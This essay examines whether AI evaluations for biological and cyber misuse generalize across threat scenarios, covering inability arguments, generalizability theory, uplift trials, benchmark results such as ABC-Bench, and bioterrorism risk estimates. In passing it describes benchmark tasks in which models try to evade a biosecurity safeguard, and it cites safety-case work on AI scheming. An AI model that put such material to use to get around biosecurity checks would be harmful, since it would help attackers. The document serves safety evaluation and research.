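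A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before models reach a perfect score. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. In June 2025 Ho and Berg described two of three common benchmarks as largely saturated, with this test as the exception. By April 2026 Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on it, well short of a perfect score but far above the expert average, which is Anthropic's mark for notable capability. In the same month SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which exceeded all expert human scores on its question-based tests. The results on its agent tasks were also strong, though less conclusive.

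Evaluators usually respond by making the tests harder, which Righetti calls a ratchet. Suppose a model has passed B, and the evaluator replaces B with E, which the model fails. The model must lack capability 4, capability 5 or both. If it lacks only 5, it can complete A, and if it lacks only 4, it can complete C. A model that fails E may therefore still be able to complete A or C, so failing E is much less reassuring than failing B would have been.

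Mythos Preview's results on known biological weapons followed a similar pattern. People using it scored well below Anthropic's mark for notable performance in the virology trial, yet the model passed both long virology tasks. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed CB-1, and applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. That was reasonable because failing one very demanding scenario didn't invalidate passes on easier ones. Anthropic also said that it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule in" and "rule out" under its newer safety policy, and that its judgements increasingly relied on subjective evidence because the model had saturated many of its most objective tests.

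OpenAI also had mixed results for GPT-Rosalind-6. After adjusting for refusals, OpenAI found that the model exceeded the High threshold on three of four biological and chemical evaluations and kept the model's High classification. One fail among four tests would have been a poor reason to remove safeguards, especially because OpenAI cautions that these tests measure specific capabilities and don't fully examine the ability to cause harm.

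### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers can set out this reasoning formally in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the claim that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to.

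Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. It has four main steps:

1. The developer states the objective, which is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer identifies risk models, each made up of an attacker, a means of harm and a target, and selects at least the easiest ones. An example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
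3. The developer chooses proxy tasks for each risk model and sets thresholds. In the example, the tasks are hacking exercises, and the model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
4. The developer runs the tests and shows that the model fell below the thresholds, and that evaluators made a sufficient effort to bring out its abilities.

Step 2 relies on the ordering argument. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model can't enable the most basic scenarios, other areas of high concern are unlikely. This works when every harder scenario includes the requirements of an easier one, but a family may have several easiest scenarios, none of which includes the requirements of another. In the example with A to E, B has the lowest difficulty score, and a model that fails B must also fail A and E, but it could still pass C and D. Under the strict assumptions,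 the evaluator would have to test B, C and D to rule out all five.

The whole argument depends on a premise between steps 3 and 4, that if the model fails the proxy tasks, the risk model is of no concern. Goemans and colleagues say that developers could support this premise with experiments that show how people at different skill levels perform, with expert judgement, or with tests of whether anyone can predict how results generalise to new conditions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring the similarity between tasks, and requiring a proxy task to predict results on similar tasks before anyone extends its findings to dissimilar ones.

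Goemans and colleagues also list ways the premise could fail. Developers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that their model does badly on, and scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines skills. The template assumes, without evidence, that the developer has identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart write that safety cases often rely on a closely related premise, that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it hasn't shown in evaluations.

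The template treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues recognise as a weakness. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, use probabilities instead. They draw a graph of how capabilities depend on each other, design tasks for those capabilities, estimate the probability that the model can solve each task, and combine the estimates. This method represents partial evidence much better. But if the graph omits a route, the calculation omits it too, however carefully the evaluators estimate the rest.

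The template's handling of novel attacks is also a more serious weakness in biology than in cybersecurity. Goemans and colleagues use proxy tasks to cover only conventional cyberattacks, because nobody can list novel ones in advance. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, but they acknowledge that harm could occur faster than developers can respond. With biological weapons, a single novel attack could be catastrophic before anyone noticed a pattern.

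### How far to trust an inability argument

The best reason to rely on a model's inability is that it doesn't depend on safeguards. If a model can't help with a task, an attacker gains nothing by getting around its filters or stealing its weights. Evaluators also have an advantage over many attackers, because they can test a version without safety training and train it further on the task. Most users have only monitored access to the released model, though developers lose this advantage if they publish the weights. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who criticize safety cases based on evaluations, think the assumption about proxy tasks may be justifiable for human misuse, provided that evaluators understand the possible routes as well as attackers do.

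That condition is also the argument's weakest point. Further tests can make evaluators more certain that a model fails on the routes they know about, but can't show that the list of routes is complete. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. Attackers make it worse because they can look for a route that the evaluators missed. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that unless these assumptions are justified, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They recommend that regulators halt development if a developer can't justify them.

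When a model fails an easy task that experts agree every known route requires, it seems too strict to refuse any inference beyond the specific tests. But models now pass many of those tasks. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", after which developers would have to argue that their countermeasures are sufficient. Anthropic has already made that change for known biological weapons. It treats several of its models as having the capability and relies on safeguards to limit the risk.

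For novel weapons, Anthropic still argues mainly from what its models can't do. Evaluators know least about the possible routes to these weapons, and much of the evidence comes from models failing demanding, open-ended tasks, which reveals little about easier routes. Developers are therefore relying on inability arguments for the scenarios where it is hardest to justify assuming that the tests cover the possible routes.

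## Whether performance on one task predicts performance on another

Two scenarios can require different capabilities and still give similar results if people or models that do well in one tend to do well in the other. In the example with scenarios A to E, a test of A could provide evidence about D even though A doesn't require capability 6. Only data can show whether this happens, and researchers who design tests for people have been collecting such data for decades.

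### Splitting a score into its parts

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out how much of the variation in test scores comes from the people tested and how much comes from other things, such as the choice of tasks. In its simplest form, it treats a person's score on a task as the overall average plus three parts:

- how good the person is in general
- how easy the task is
- how much better or worse this person does on this task than the first two parts would predict, which also includes random error

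Each part has a variance, written V(p) for people, V(t) for tasks and V(pt) for the combination of the two. If V(pt) is large, people who do well on one task often do badly on another.

A tester who only wants to rank people can ignore V(t), because a hard task lowers everyone's score equally. The reliability of a ranking based on n tasks is V(p) / (V(p) + V(pt)/n). This is roughly the expected correlation between people's average scores on two sets of n tasks from the same pool. With n = 1, it is the expected correlation between scores on two single tasks.

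A test of whether someone has reached a fixed level has to account for task difficulty, because a weak candidate could pass if the task is easy. The formula becomes V(p) / (V(p) + (V(t) + V(pt))/n). The table uses invented variances, with V(p) = 0.3 and V(pt) = 0.5 throughout.

| Number of tasks | Ranking | Fixed level, tasks similar in difficulty (V(t) = 0.1) | Fixed level, tasks very different in difficulty (V(t) = 1.5) |
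|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

With these numbers, performance on a single task poorly predicts how people would rank on others. It takes seven tasks to reach a reliability of 0.8, which testers often treat as acceptable. If the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, even ten aren't enough to judge reliably whether someone reaches a fixed level.

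In an evaluation of AI models, the model corresponds to the person and the threat scenario to the task. Capability thresholds are fixed levels, so the last two columns match the developer's problem more closely than the first column does.

### What tests of people have found

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied this method to practical science tests. In one part of the study, 186 pupils aged about 10 to 12 each did three experiments: measuring how well paper towels absorb water, working out what was inside an electrical "mystery box", and finding out which surroundings sow bugs prefer. Performance varied significantly from one experiment to the next, and the choice of task was the main source of measurement error. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that testers need many tasks to measure achievement in mathematics and science reliably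 at this age. Three school experiments probably have more in common than two stages of a weapons programme, so there is little reason to expect performance to carry over much better between threat scenarios.

*Generalizability theory and example* works through data from a voluntary statewide science assessment in California in 1989–90, in which pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. The variance between pupils was 0.298 and the variance in task difficulty was 0.092, close to the values in the third column of the table. Under one test design the coefficient was 0.73 for ranking pupils and 0.70 for judging their absolute level, and under another it was 0.82 and 0.80. Judging absolute level was only slightly less reliable than ranking because the five tasks were similar in difficulty. Threat scenarios can range from near-routine work to work that nobody has done, so the gap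 in reliability could be much wider for them.

A pupil's score depended on the method of testing as well as the task. Researchers can test the same science with a hands-on experiment, a computer simulation or written questions, and Shavelson and colleagues found that results from different methods did not converge. An evaluator who uses a written plan in scenario A to draw a conclusion about laboratory work in scenario B is changing both the task and the method.

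A reasonable objection to the finding about tasks is that some of the variation the researchers attributed to tasks may have come from when pupils did them. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up to the 1993 work, acknowledges that pupils usually do each task only once. If a pupil does badly on the mystery box, a single attempt can't show whether the pupil is bad at that kind of problem or just did worse than usual that time.

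Evaluators of AI models can deal with this problem much more easily, because they can run the same model on the same task many times. It remains in human uplift trials, because someone who has spent 16 hours on a plan can't repeat the task as if for the first time.

Medical educators call a similar finding case specificity. Elstein and colleagues reported in 1978 that doctors who reasoned well about one case did not reliably reason well about the next, which was a problem for examiners who relied on a long examination of one patient. Many medical schools now use the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, a series of short stations. *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* (Bloch and Norman, 2012), a guide to the statistics for medical educators, covers this examination among others. The problem also affects tests of job performance. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment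 for the Workplace* (1991) lists the choice of tasks and differences between scorers among the reasons scores on complex practical tests may vary.

These findings affect how evaluators should spend money on grading. Suppose disagreement between graders adds a variance of 0.1 to the invented example. With one task and one grader, the coefficient for ranking is 0.33. Adding a second grader raises it to only 0.35, while adding a second task, with one grader per task, raises it to 0.50. Anthropic's detailed rubrics and multiple expert graders make a score on one plan more trustworthy, but they can't show how the same people would have done on a different plan.

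### How many scenarios an uplift trial needs

A similar calculation applies to uplift trials that estimate the average uplift across a family. If an evaluator draws k scenarios at random from a large family and divides N participants equally among them, the variance of the estimate is T/k + S/N. T is the variance in true uplift across scenarios. S reflects differences between individual participants, and is four times the variance of individual scores if half the participants have the model.

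In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1. T is 0.01, so the true uplift typically differs from the family average by about 0.1, or 10 percentage points. S is 0.16, so individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Participants | Scenarios | T/k | S/N | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0016 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.060 |
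| 28 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0057 | 0.125 |
| 28 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0057 | 0.091 |

Recruiting ten times as many people for the same scenario barely improves the estimate. The standard error can't fall below 0.1 however many take part, because the extra participants provide no information about other scenarios. Spreading 100 people over five scenarios cuts the error by almost half. The last two rows use 28 people, the size of Anthropic's virology trial, and show that even a small trial would benefit from using more scenarios.

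A trial of one scenario can also look more precise than it is. Suppose 100 people take part and the measured uplift is 0.15. The usual calculation accounts only for variation among participants and gives a standard error of 0.04, so the 95% range is about 0.07 to 0.23. That range is correct for the tested scenario, but the range for the family average is about −0.06 to 0.36, which includes zero. Researchers can't estimate this extra uncertainty from the trial alone, because data from one scenario contain no information about T.

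Adding scenarios also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Each scenario needs its own task, rubric and expert graders. With 20 people per scenario, the standard error for each is about 0.09, so the trial would be poor at identifying the scenario with the highest uplift. An evaluator who is mainly worried about one scenario may reasonably prefer to test that one well.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator draws scenarios at random, but in practice evaluators choose them by hand. Suppose half the scenarios in a family have an uplift of 0.05 and the other half have an uplift of 0.25, so the average is 0.15. An evaluator who picks five scenarios from the first half will get an estimate near 0.05, and the close agreement between the five will make it look reliable. Adding more scenarios from that half would make the wrong estimate look even more reliable. The formula can also overstate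 the error. If a family has only five scenarios and the evaluator tests all of them, the T/k term disappears because no scenarios are left untested.

### Evidence that AI models' scores move together

We can't infer the variances for AI models from those measured in schoolchildren, because models learn differently and vary in different ways. Carry-over might be stronger for models, because developers usually improve many abilities at once through more computing power, more data and better training. A model that is better at one task is therefore likely to be better at others.

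The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic tracks its own models' progress with an internal version. A single number is a useful summary only if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest.

Scores on different biology benchmarks have also risen together. According to Ho and Berg, models were below the human expert baseline on most public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and had clearly passed it on most of them by mid-2025. These benchmarks ranged from textbook-style questions to interpreting figures and correcting laboratory protocols. A forecaster who assumed in 2023 that progress on one would accompany progress on the others would have been broadly right.

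This kind of correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. In the invented example, V(p) was 0.3 and the expected correlation between two tasks was 0.375. If the comparison included models from several years, some very weak and some very strong, V(p) might be 3. The expected correlation would then rise to 0.86, even though each model's scores would be as uneven as before.

In another invented example, three old models score 20, 25 and 30 on scenario A and 30, 25 and 20 on scenario B. Three new models score 70, 75 and 80 on A and 80, 75 and 70 on B. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.95. Within each generation it is −1, so the model that does best on A does worst on B. The high overall correlation helps predict that the next generation will do better on both scenarios, but it would mislead an evaluator who used A to decide which of two new models is more dangerous in B.

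A shared weakness in the tests can also produce a correlation. If every benchmark consists of questions with short written answers, a model that is good at such questions will do well on all of them, regardless of what it could do in a laboratory. The correlation between more realistic tests is hard to check because few models have been run on the same ones. Ho and Berg noted that, apart from saturated public benchmarks, outsiders rarely know how one company's model would perform on another company's biology tests.

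### An uneven profile in one model

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a single model's results can vary across biology tasks. In the computational biology test with Dyno Therapeutics, the model had to predict how well biological sequences would work and then design better ones. Anthropic reports that its average performance was above the 75th percentile of the human specialists on both parts and above the 90th on prediction, but below the best human. It also passed both long virology tasks. But on a test of whether a model can get past a biosecurity safeguard, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, two older models that it beat at sequence design.

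Mythos Preview beat its predecessors on sequence design but not on the safeguard test, so an evaluator who had run only one of these tests would have misjudged how it compared with them on the other. Both tests involve biological sequences and take place on a computer, so they have much more in common than many pairs of threat scenarios.

The order of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also changed. Opus 4.5 was notably worse at the sequence task, but people did slightly better with it in the virology trial, where they had an extra day.

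One reason to be cautious about these reversals is that some tests are faulty, and a faulty test will correlate poorly with other tests. Anthropic dropped some short computational biology tasks from the Mythos Preview assessment partly because it had found problems with how they were specified and scored.

For each automated test, Anthropic also reports the highest score that any snapshot of the model achieved. This is a sensible precaution when the aim is to find the model's upper limit. But the best scores on two tasks may come from different snapshots, so the published scores may not describe any single snapshot. Someone who wants to know whether abilities are correlated would need each snapshot's scores.

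### Three tasks from one benchmark

ABC-Bench, the agent benchmark whose three tasks follow one potential path to harm, allows a more direct comparison because Liu and colleagues ran the same eight models ten times on each task. The tasks, in order, are to design pieces of DNA to a specification, evade a safeguard, and write a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure. Scores run from 0 to 1 and exclude refusals.

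| Test-taker | Design | Safeguard evasion | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | Refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | Refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | Refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
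| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

\* The model refused at least half of the attempts, so the score is less certain.

Across all eight models, the correlation between scores on the design task and scores on programming the robot is about −0.15. Without the three models that mostly refused the design task, it is about 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4 was second best at design and the worst at programming the robot, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest design score and a perfect score with the robot.

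Five or eight models are far too few to estimate a correlation well. Several scores are also close to the maximum, which makes it hard to distinguish the better models and tends to weaken any correlation. The figures are compatible with a moderate positive relationship, but they would be surprising if one task were a close substitute for the other.

Variation between runs doesn't easily explain the gap between Sonnet 4's two scores. Its robot score varied a great deal and has a standard error of 0.14, but its design score was 0.45 higher, about three standard errors. With ten repetitions, researchers can distinguish a difference between tasks from variation between occasions, which they could not do with pupils who did each task once.

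The broader conclusion that models had reached expert level did hold across tasks, since every model that gave enough answers scored above the median human expert on all three. However, Liu and colleagues think the human scores may be too low, because the experts had to write code and some lost points through programming mistakes. A biologist would normally do the design task with a dedicated program or by hand. Because all three tasks can largely be done by writing code, success on them may partly reflect a shared coding skill that would matter less for obtaining materials or working at a bench.

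The four models that attempted the safeguard task averaged about 0.55 on it, compared with 0.85 on the design task and 0.70 on the robot task. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because published protocols cover the other two tasks, while the safeguard task requires applying knowledge to a new problem. Anthropic's red-teamers similarly described Mythos Preview as strong at combining published work and weak at novel approaches. If this pattern is general, results should carry over better between two scenarios that both rely on published methods than from a known threat to a novel one.

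Scores are missing because half of the models refused all or nearly all of the safeguard task, even though the prompt hid its purpose. Models are most likely to refuse the tasks that most resemble real misuse, so public comparisons have the least data on the tasks for which evaluators most need to know whether abilities carry over. Developers can avoid this problem by testing versions without safety training, but outsiders usually can't.

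### The same task with a different target

Performance might carry over better when only one detail of a task changes. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this in a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, with seven recent models working as agents with specialised biological software that normally requires expertise.

The first part tested whether the models could choose suitable software for a given job. Of the 61 questions, 32 described only the function needed, and the other 29 placed the job in a biological project that carried some risk. Many models scored around 80% on the plain questions. Every model did worse on the questions with a scenario, and many scored between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

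The drop suggests that knowing what a tool does is easier than knowing when to use it. But Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the scenario questions may just have been harder or covered different material. To isolate the effect of context, an evaluator would need to pair each plain question with one about the same function within a project.

In the second part, the agents had to use two pieces of software, with ten attempts per agent for each version of the instructions. One was a protein design program, which the agents used first on a harmless fluorescent protein and then on a viral protein. This is close to a direct test of a proxy task, because the target changes but the software and the goal stay the same.

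The agents completed the work more reliably for the harmless protein than for the viral one. The program came with a tutorial on the harmless protein, and all the data for that protein were in one place. The viral protein had no tutorial, and the agents often failed to combine its data, which came from two sources. These differences had nothing to do with danger, but an evaluator who relied on the harmless version would have overestimated how well the agents could handle the viral one.

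The value of extra information did not carry over either. More detailed instructions helped with the harmless protein, partly because they stated how long the new protein should be, but agents did worse with the viral protein as the instructions became more detailed. Lee and colleagues speculate that the added details drew attention to one data source and away from the other. A trial that gives users a fixed set of instructions in scenario A may therefore be a poor predictor of how much those instructions would help in scenario B.

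With ten attempts per target, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed six times or fewer about one time in eight, so a difference of two or three successes between targets is weak evidence by itself. Refusals also prevented a full comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, probably two of the most capable models in the study, rarely or never completed the viral tasks because they refused or their content filters blocked the work.

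Many failed attempts were sensible apart from one mistake. For example, Grok 4.3 often gave up on the design program for both proteins when it found that the computer had no graphics processors, although its instructions had said they weren't required. This would make Grok's scores on the two tasks look related for a reason that has nothing to do with biology and that a user could fix with one message. Evaluators should therefore check the records of failed attempts for common causes before treating a correlation as evidence of shared biological ability.

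Lee and colleagues also tested each tool separately. They say agents might do equally well when using several tools in sequence, but that confirming this would require further tests.

### Why a correlation does not carry a level across

Even when scores on two tasks are perfectly correlated, a model can reach a dangerous level on one and not on the other. Suppose three hypothetical models score 40, 60 and 80 on scenario A and 4, 6 and 8 on scenario B. The correlation is 1, and both scenarios rank the models in the same order. If a score of 50 marks a dangerous level in both scenarios, two of the models have reached it in A and none is close to it in B. If the scores on B were instead 88, 92 and 96, the correlation would still be 1, but all three models would have reached the dangerous level in B, including the one that scored only 40 on A.

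The correlation between two tasks measures only whether models that score above average on one also score above average on the other, not how high the scores are. It leaves out the differences in difficulty between tasks, written V(t) in generalizability theory. An index built from many benchmarks can therefore rank models well without showing what any of them can do in a particular threat scenario.

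To estimate a model's score on test B from its score on test A, an evaluator needs some models that have taken both. From their scores, the evaluator can work out what score on B usually accompanies a given score on A, and how much individual models differ from this. They can differ a lot even when the correlation looks strong. With a correlation of 0.8, knowing a model's score on A reduces the typical error in predicting its score on B by 40%. With a correlation of 0.375, the figure for two single tasks in the first invented example, it reduces the error by only 7%.

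This method becomes less reliable when a new model scores higher on A than any earlier one, because the relationship between the two scores may change in that range and there are no data on it. The method also requires scores on B, which evaluators often lack because B was too expensive or too dangerous to test. They then have to assume that B is related to A in the same way as another task they have tested.

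Anthropic concluded from the sequence design test that Mythos Preview could match top specialists on a comparable task of similar length, but that the implications for longer tasks were unclear. The human participants spent no more than two or three hours on the problem. A model could match them over that time and still fall behind in a months-long project, where people learn from failed experiments and change their plans.

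Comparing models with human experts can make performance on one task seem to predict performance on another when it doesn't. A virologist who can answer hard questions about laboratory problems has usually spent years in a laboratory, so among people a high score is a sign of practical skill. A language model can learn the answers without the practice. Mythos Preview scored more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but that doesn't mean it has the experts' other abilities. Evaluators should therefore check which abilities occur together in models rather than assume the pattern found in people.

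### From written scores to laboratory success

A typical test differs most from a real threat scenario in that it involves written or computer work rather than physical work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to a model produced no significant improvement. This suggests that uplift on computer tasks is a poor predictor of uplift in laboratory work. But the two studies used different tasks, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

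The physical part of ABC-Bench gave a more encouraging result for written tests. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real laboratory robot, and all three experiments worked. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task, where it didn't always check its own work. In the laboratory, a person passed error messages back to the model until the program ran. The simulated score therefore understated what the model could do with a little help.

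This evidence comes from one model on one well-documented procedure, carried out with a commercial kit. If the true success rate were only 37%, three successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. The robot also removed most of the need for manual skill, and that need is the main reason to doubt that written scores predict laboratory success. The result therefore applies better to an actor with an automated laboratory than to a novice working by hand.

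Computer-based designs need the same caution. From their agents' successful attempts, Lee and colleagues selected six protein designs whose predicted structures closely resembled the originals. Nobody made the proteins, and the researchers stress that the resemblance doesn't show the proteins would work. Their scoring checked whether the agent had operated the software properly, so a design that would fail in the laboratory could still get a perfect score.

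Some written tests are also closer to laboratory work than others. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than two other common benchmarks because its questions draw on practical experience that people rarely write down. They are less impressed by a test in which models look for errors inserted into published protocols. Such errors may not resemble the ones people make, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

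Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory trial can overstate uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It can also understate uplift, because volunteers have less time and motivation than a determined attacker.

To test the link better, evaluators could give the same participants written and physical versions of several harmless tasks, some with a model and some without. They could then see whether the people who write the best plans also do the best laboratory work, and whether the model improves both by similar amounts. With only one task, they again could not tell whether the result was specific to that task.

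## From one scenario to an estimate of risk across the family

Even an exact measure of how much a model helps people in one threat scenario is not enough to estimate the risk it adds across the family. That risk also depends on how often people attempt each scenario, how likely they are to succeed without the model, and how much harm a success would do. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of whether language models improve access to dangerous information. They argued that even a clear improvement would not establish how much more likely a successful attack becomes, and recommended analysing the whole chain from intention to harm. Their evidence came from GPT-4-era models, so their conclusion that current models posed no immediate risk is out of date, but their argument about the chain doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

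### The family's risk as a sum

For each scenario, let N be the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from a success. The family's expected yearly harm is the sum of N × P × H over all its scenarios, and the model's contribution is that sum with the model minus the same sum without it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula to compare developers' thresholds. The numbers in this example are invented:

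| Scenario | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Harm per success | Yearly harm without the model | Yearly harm with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2% | 4% | 50 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 20 | 5% | 5% | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 1 | 1% | 5% | 60 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Family | | | | | 9.6 | 16.0 |

The model raises the family's expected harm by two-thirds from a baseline of 9.6. An evaluator who tested only A, found that success doubles there, and assumed the same for B and C would predict a total of 19.2. Testing only B would suggest no change, and testing only C would suggest a fivefold rise to 48. All three predictions are wrong, even though each trial measured its own scenario without error. The model multiplies the success rate most in C but adds more harm in A, because people attempt A four times as often as C and succeed at it more often without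 the model.

A trial also can't show whether a model changes the number of attempts, because the organisers decide who takes part. If the model led more people to try A, raising attempts from 4 to 6 a year, A's expected harm with the model would be 12 instead of 8.

### Righetti's estimate for one scenario

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, estimates all of these quantities for a scenario called "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". In this scenario, one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

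The report places this scenario in a taxonomy of five levels of actor, five classes of agent, four ways of acquiring the agent and four routes to harm. That makes 400 combinations, and the scenario covers two of them. Many of the others are implausible, so the scenario's share of the combinations is a poor guide to its share of the risk, but Righetti states that other threat models need separate analysis.

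The estimate multiplies six quantities:

1. The number of people with the relevant education and enough money is about 150,000 for laboratory biologists with doctorates, 20 million for people with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million for everyone else. Righetti extrapolated these figures mainly from US population data.
2. The share who could make the virus in a working laboratory is about 20%, 1% and 0.1% for the three groups. Experts disagreed strongly about this, so Righetti combined earlier estimates, a survey of 46 subject-matter experts and 22 forecasters with strong records, and error rates in other technical work such as surgery.
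3. The share of those people who would also overcome real-world obstacles, such as detection by the police, is about 67% for the first group and 26% for the other two. Here Righetti used reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to suggest a rate. They included terrorist plots and high-value heists.
4. The share who would try in a given year is about 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million. These figures come from a handful of historical cases and from comparisons with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents.
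5. The chance that a release would become an epidemic is about 20%, based largely on private conversations with experts.
6. The number of deaths in such an epidemic is about 2.5 million, based on records of natural epidemics.

Together these give a yearly probability of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then estimates how this probability would change if a future model passed two tests. In one, a randomised trial would find that the model enabled an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a specified virus in a laboratory. In the other, expert judges would rate attack plans written with the model's help as satisfactory. If a model passed both and developers added no safeguards, the yearly probability would rise to 1.05%, with a range from 0.15% to about 13%. Hong and colleagues found no such improvement in their laboratory trial of mid-2025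 models.

Only part of the sevenfold rise comes from what the laboratory trial would measure. If only the laboratory success rate of people with science or engineering degrees changes, from 1% to 11%, Righetti's central values give a yearly probability of about 0.5%. The rest of the rise comes from his judgement that such a model would also double the success rate of people with doctorates, raise everyone else's tenfold and encourage more people to try. So even within one narrow scenario, much of the estimate depends on extending a result from one group of people to others.

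The overlap between the two ranges doesn't put the rise itself in doubt, because some errors would change both probabilities by the same factor. If people are ten times less willing to attempt an attack than Righetti thinks, both probabilities fall by a factor of ten and their ratio stays the same. The ratio is therefore less uncertain than either probability. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the report gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, which is a similar ratio. But they had seen Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been.

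Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such a model, because it leaves out more capable actors. But the sevenfold ratio may be too high for the family. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for a model to help. If the yearly probability for the rest of the family rose from 1% to 1.5%, the family's total would rise from 1.15% to 2.55%, a ratio of about 2.2.

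Adding Righetti's estimate to estimates for other scenarios would also require care about whether each figure is a median or a mean. He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year without the model and 14,000 with it. The first figure is the median of his simulations, while multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750. Adding medians understates the expected total when a small chance of very high harm accounts for much of that total. For example, if an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a scenario's expected harm is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 100, the median is 1 but the mean is 10.9. For three such scenarios, the medians add up to 3, but the expected total is 32.7.

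A lower bound can still be enough to justify action. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer that accepted this figure would not need to model any other scenario before adding safeguards.

### Choosing a set of scenarios to model

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to represent a whole domain with a small set of scenarios. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, and they developed their approach on cyberattacks. They describe these by actor, target and type of attack, which gives 560 combinations, and then narrow the combinations down in two stages.

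First, they favour scenarios that have been common in the past, add some new features for variety, and remove unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then make sure the set reflects the main ways a language model could help attackers: providing important capabilities, letting them do more in the same time, and making new kinds of attack possible. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), reports that the team settled on nine scenarios after several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts.

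These rules can conflict, because past frequency is a weak guide to what people will attempt with a capable model. If analysts exclude amateur attacks on well-guarded targets before they consider what the model can do, they may exclude the scenario in which risk would rise most. The rule about new kinds of attack reduces this problem, but only for attacks the analysts can imagine.

Nine scenarios are fewer than 2% of 560, but they could account for most of the harm if a few kinds of attack cause most of it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 22 experts, says there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. It describes coverage as incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have much more data than they do for biological attacks.

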